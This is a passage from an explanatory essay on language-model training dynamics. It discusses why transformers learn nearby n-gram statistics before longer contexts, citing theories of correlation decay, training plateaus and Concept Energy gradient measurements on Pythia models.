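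All the trigram predictions together, including those for the 8,000 cases where "tea" never follows, would lower the loss by another 2,690 bits, which is more than the bigram saves. The trigrams still come later in this example because no single trigram weight gets much of that gain. In real text, the contexts with larger gains are usually also the ones whose signal is more pooled, so it is hard to tell how much each factor matters.

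Small counts are also noisier. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 3% from one sample of text to another, and a count of 20 by about 22%.

A transformer uses the same weights for many trigrams, so what it learns from "drank cold tea" can also help with "sipped cold tea". This makes the real disadvantage smaller than 46 to 1. Common optimisers such as Adam reduce it further by dividing each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients.

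Pooling might also explain why the transformer that Choshen and colleagues studied at first behaved more like models that ignore word order than like n-gram models. A weight that raises the probability of "bank" whenever "river" is among the last five words is trained on examples from all five positions, while a weight tied to one position is trained only on examples with "river" in that position.

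### Why nearer tokens come before distant ones

The example shows why a model learns pairs before triples, but the words in a pair don't have to be adjacent. "Cold" and a word ten tokens later are also a pair.

The theory that Belrose and colleagues offer for their n-gram results also doesn't explain why a network would learn from nearby tokens before distant ones. They write a network's expected loss as a power series around its average input. The k-th-order terms depend on the k-th-order moments of the data, such as averages and correlations, and they prove that for text these moments correspond to n-gram frequencies. The coefficients shrink as $1/k!$, so the higher-order terms should hardly affect the loss at the start of training. They present this argument as a motivation, since it assumes that the network's derivatives behave well at the start. It implies that the network learns pairs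 of tokens before triples, but the tokens in a pair can be at any two positions.

Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and Cagnetta and colleagues built a theory on this. Suppose two tokens each make up 1% of a text. If they were unrelated, the second would appear exactly $n$ positions after the first at 0.01% of positions. If the true figure is 0.011%, a million tokens contain 110 such pairs instead of 100, which is hard to distinguish from chance because a count of 100 typically varies by 10. In 100 million tokens, the count is 11,000 instead of 10,000, with a typical variation of only 100. If the correlation were a tenth as strong, the count would be 10,100, which is borderline again. A correlation that is ten times weaker therefore takes a hundred times as much text to detect.

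If the strongest correlation at distance $n$ falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the longest usable context after $P$ tokens of training text therefore grows as

$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, doubling the range would take four times as much text. The theory divides the loss into the uncertainty that remains with this much context and the model's errors $\mathcal E_n$ in using each token within it:

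$$\mathcal L(P) \approx H_{n^*(P)} + \sum_{n=1}^{n^*(P)} \mathcal E_n(P)$$

If the errors shrink faster than the first term, the loss above its floor falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, where $\gamma$ is the exponent for how fast uncertainty falls with context. Both exponents come from measurements, so the prediction needs no fitting to the loss curve. It agrees well with the losses of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on TinyStories and WikiText. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths have the same shape after rescaling by the two exponents, and they roughly do.

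Whether the assumption about errors holds depends on the network. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for n-gram models and shallow networks, which need far more examples as the context gets wider. The simple model of "cold tea" is one of these. Deep networks apparently learn most of the structure within their usable range quickly, so on this account their range is the limiting factor.

The experiments trained a separate model for each amount of text, so they show the effect of data rather than of training time. In a run that goes through its text once, the amount of text seen so far limits how much context the model can use, but the model may be well short of that limit. Between step 1,000 and the end of a Pythia run, the amount of text seen grows 143-fold, so with $\beta = 1$ the limit would rise 12-fold.

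An earlier version of the theory, *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), used artificial text generated by a hierarchy of grammar rules. With more data, a network could detect longer-range correlations, which let it build a deeper representation of the hierarchy. The rules were context-free, so each applied regardless of the surrounding words. Such rules can describe most but not all of the syntax of natural languages. They also made correlations fall in steps with distance, unlike those in real text.

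### How training gets stuck on part of the context

The account so far suggests that models gradually learn to use longer contexts. On some artificial tasks, however, performance plateaus for a long time and then improves suddenly.

"Savings bank" and "river bank" again show why this can happen. A bigram model gives "account" a 40% probability after both, which is 30 points too low after "savings bank" and 30 points too high after "river bank". Changing a weight that affects both cases equally would help one prediction as much as it hurt the other, so that weight's gradient is zero. Only a weight that affects the two cases differently can reduce the loss, and a model that ignores the earlier token may not have such a weight yet.

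*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves a general version of this. Each weight's gradient is the average of the prediction error times the weight's effect on the prediction. If the prediction and these effects depend only on the last few tokens, and the prediction is correct on average for every sequence of those tokens, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero.

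They then construct a two-layer transformer in which this happens. Each head in the first layer fetches one earlier token, and the second layer finds earlier places in the sequence with the same recent tokens and averages what came next. Switching off some of the heads turns an n-gram predictor into one that uses less context. While a head is off, the second layer doesn't use it, so changes to the head don't affect the output. Because the head provides nothing, training also doesn't push the second layer to start using it.

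In the main experiment, each sequence had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five and its own random rule for how each token depends on the previous two. The loss fell in steps. Both attention heads at first attended equally to all earlier tokens, then both attended to the previous token, and finally one switched to the token before that. When each token depended on the previous three, the loss plateaued at values that matched the losses of predictors that use less of the context.

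The proof requires infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It shows that there are places where training could stall, but not that training reaches them or how long it stays there. The theory explains the plateaus but not why the heads in the experiment settled on the previous token first. In these random sequences, the token two positions back is as informative as the previous one, and Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a model can also stall while using only a more distant token.

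Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, had found similar stages on a simpler task. Each sequence uses two or three symbols, and each symbol depends only on the one before it. The probabilities differ between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. If "2" has so far been followed by "1" six times, by "2" once and never by "3", adding one to each count gives the best estimates for the next symbol after a "2", which are 70%, 20% and 10%.

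Small transformers first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequencies of symbols in the sequence, and then switched abruptly to using pairs of symbols. The frequency stage may have delayed the switch to this longer context. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences in which overall frequencies didn't help with prediction, the models learned to use pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

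Their analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that the change is abrupt because improvement in either layer speeds up the other. The first layer gets a useful learning signal only to the extent that the second layer is close to its correct weights. During training, the first layer also develops a preference for looking back an odd number of tokens, although only the previous token is useful. Real transformers trained on this task do the same, so context doesn't always widen steadily.

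Both tasks differ greatly from ordinary pre-training. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. The probabilities also change with every sequence, whereas English bigrams stay much the same from text to text, so a model can store them in its weights. Natural text also contains a huge number of dependencies that differ in strength and frequency. If a model learned each dependency abruptly but at a different time, the total loss could still fall smoothly.

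### Measuring which information the gradients act on

Wang and colleagues made the most direct measurement by comparing the gradients of the loss with the directions that probes use. They compute their measure, Concept Energy, in five steps for each layer and checkpoint.

1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as the current token's part of speech, from the hidden states. Its weights define one or more directions.
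2. Calculate how the next-token loss at a position would change with small changes to the hidden state there. This gradient is a vector of the same size as the hidden state.
3. Measure what share of the gradients' total squared length lies along the probe's directions.
4. Divide this by the share that random directions would get on average, and take the logarithm to base 2.
5. Repeat the calculation for a control probe trained on random labels, and subtract.

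In Pythia 410M, a hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so a random direction gets 1/1,024 of the total on average. If the real probe's direction gets 4/1,024 and the control's gets 2/1,024, the scores are 2 bits and 1 bit, and the Concept Energy is the difference, 1 bit. A positive value means the loss is more sensitive to the property than to an arbitrary labelling of the same tokens.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 properties, five of them n-gram statistics, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1B, using text from WikiText. The table gives the results for Pythia 1B. "Association" is the PMI that the furthest token of the n-gram adds, and the middle columns show how many of the measurements across layers and checkpoints were positive.

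| Property | Positive, steps 1–32 | Positive, from step 64 | Variance the best probe explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 64% | 98% | 89% |
| Bigram log-probability | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Bigram association | 75% | 85% | 63% |
| Trigram log-probability | 50% | 80% | 76% |
| Trigram association | 22% | 62% | 18% |

Most properties have a Concept Energy close to zero for the first 32 steps, but unigram and bigram log-probability rise from step 16. The median Concept Energy across layers for trigram association stays near zero throughout, although the five lowest layers each peak at step 128.

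One would expect this order if short contexts provide the strongest signal, but the last row is weak evidence. The best probe explains only 18% of the variance in trigram association, so its direction may be mostly wrong. A low Concept Energy along a poor direction doesn't show that the loss is insensitive to trigrams.

The n-gram properties also describe the current token, given the tokens before it, whereas the model already has that token as input and is predicting the next one. So the measurement shows when the loss becomes sensitive to how common or expected the current token was, which is related to but different from learning n-gram predictions.

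Wang and colleagues also asked whether gradients line up with a property before the property becomes easier to read. They compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia 410M and for 9 in Pythia 1B. These counts depend heavily on which point in Concept Energy is used. They fall to 8 and 7 with the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 in both models with the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated.

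In both models, the first peak also came before the outputs most closely matched unigram, bigram and trigram predictions. For unigrams, the closest match was at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. The outputs then moved away from token frequencies, but unigram log-probability stayed easy to read from the hidden states. Its Concept Energy was also high again in the middle and late parts of training, so the loss apparently remains sensitive to token frequency long after the unigram phase. Across all properties, about 45% of the layer curves have more than one peak, so the models don't seem to finish learning one context width before starting on the next.

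### Gradients from later tokens

Concept Energy uses only the loss at the hidden state's own position. In training, a hidden state also receives gradients from later positions, because attention lets them read it. If $\ell_s$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $s$, the full gradient for the hidden state at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + \sum_{s > t} \frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_t}$$

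Training feeds the model the real text rather than its own predictions, so one pass is enough to calculate all of these losses. For this reason, Conklin and colleagues measure information about the following text at the same widths as information about the preceding text. In the final layer the sum is zero because no later position uses those states.

In "The keys to the cabinet are", whether "keys" is singular or plural hardly matters for predicting "to", but it matters three tokens later for predicting "is" or "are". The error on that later prediction trains the model to keep the information in the hidden state at "keys", where it would otherwise be of little use.

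The same route may delay longer contexts. A gradient from "are" can improve the hidden state at "keys" only if some attention head already passes information from one to the other. If no head does, the signal is weak or absent, much as in the two-layer models that stall. A bigram prediction doesn't need an attention head, because a path from the current token's embedding to the output exists from the start. The architecture therefore gives short contexts an advantage independent of how common they are.

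Much of the information that helps a model predict the next token, such as the topic, also helps it predict later ones. So even though the model has an incentive to keep information for later, it's hard to tell how much it keeps for that reason alone. Training a second model with the gradients from later positions blocked would help measure this. The more its loss exceeds the ordinary model's, the more the ordinary model depends on preparing for later tokens.

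### What would count against this account

The most obvious difficulty for this account is that induction heads form abruptly in many models. If only the size of gains and the frequency of examples mattered, we would expect abilities to improve roughly in proportion to the evidence. The plateau results show that abrupt changes are compatible with learning short contexts first, but they also make the account less able to predict when those changes happen. How long a model takes to leave a plateau may depend on its starting weights and on random noise as much as on the size of the gain.

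Some apparent jumps are also more gradual inside the model. Wang and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Pythia 410M. A probe's ability to read the verb's number improved fastest around step 300, and the gradients aligned with that number around step 360. The model's ability to choose correct sentences over incorrect ones improved fastest much later, around step 1,400.

The German trigrams that Quirke and colleagues studied are a different kind of counterexample. Pythia 70M came to depend on the German neuron to predict these trigrams long after it had learned them. Its predictions of them hardly improved as a result, so that improvement can't explain the change. If the benefit lies in other text, we can't predict what a model will learn next by listing the gains from each context width separately.

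The strongest evidence against the account would be a model that learned distant dependencies first even though nearby ones were stronger and more common, but nobody has reported this for natural text. Mamba and RWKV go through the n-gram stages in the same order as transformers. This suggests that the order comes mainly from the text, though these networks, like transformers, may find recent tokens easier to use.

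Changing the text would test more directly whether its statistics determine the order of learning. One could interleave two unrelated documents, taking a token from each in turn, so that the previous token carries almost no information and the token two positions back carries what the previous one normally would. If the statistics determine the order, a model trained on these sequences should learn to use the token two positions back and largely ignore the nearest one. If it still began with the nearest token, or took much longer to learn the same bigrams than it does on ordinary text, that would suggest the architecture plays a larger role.
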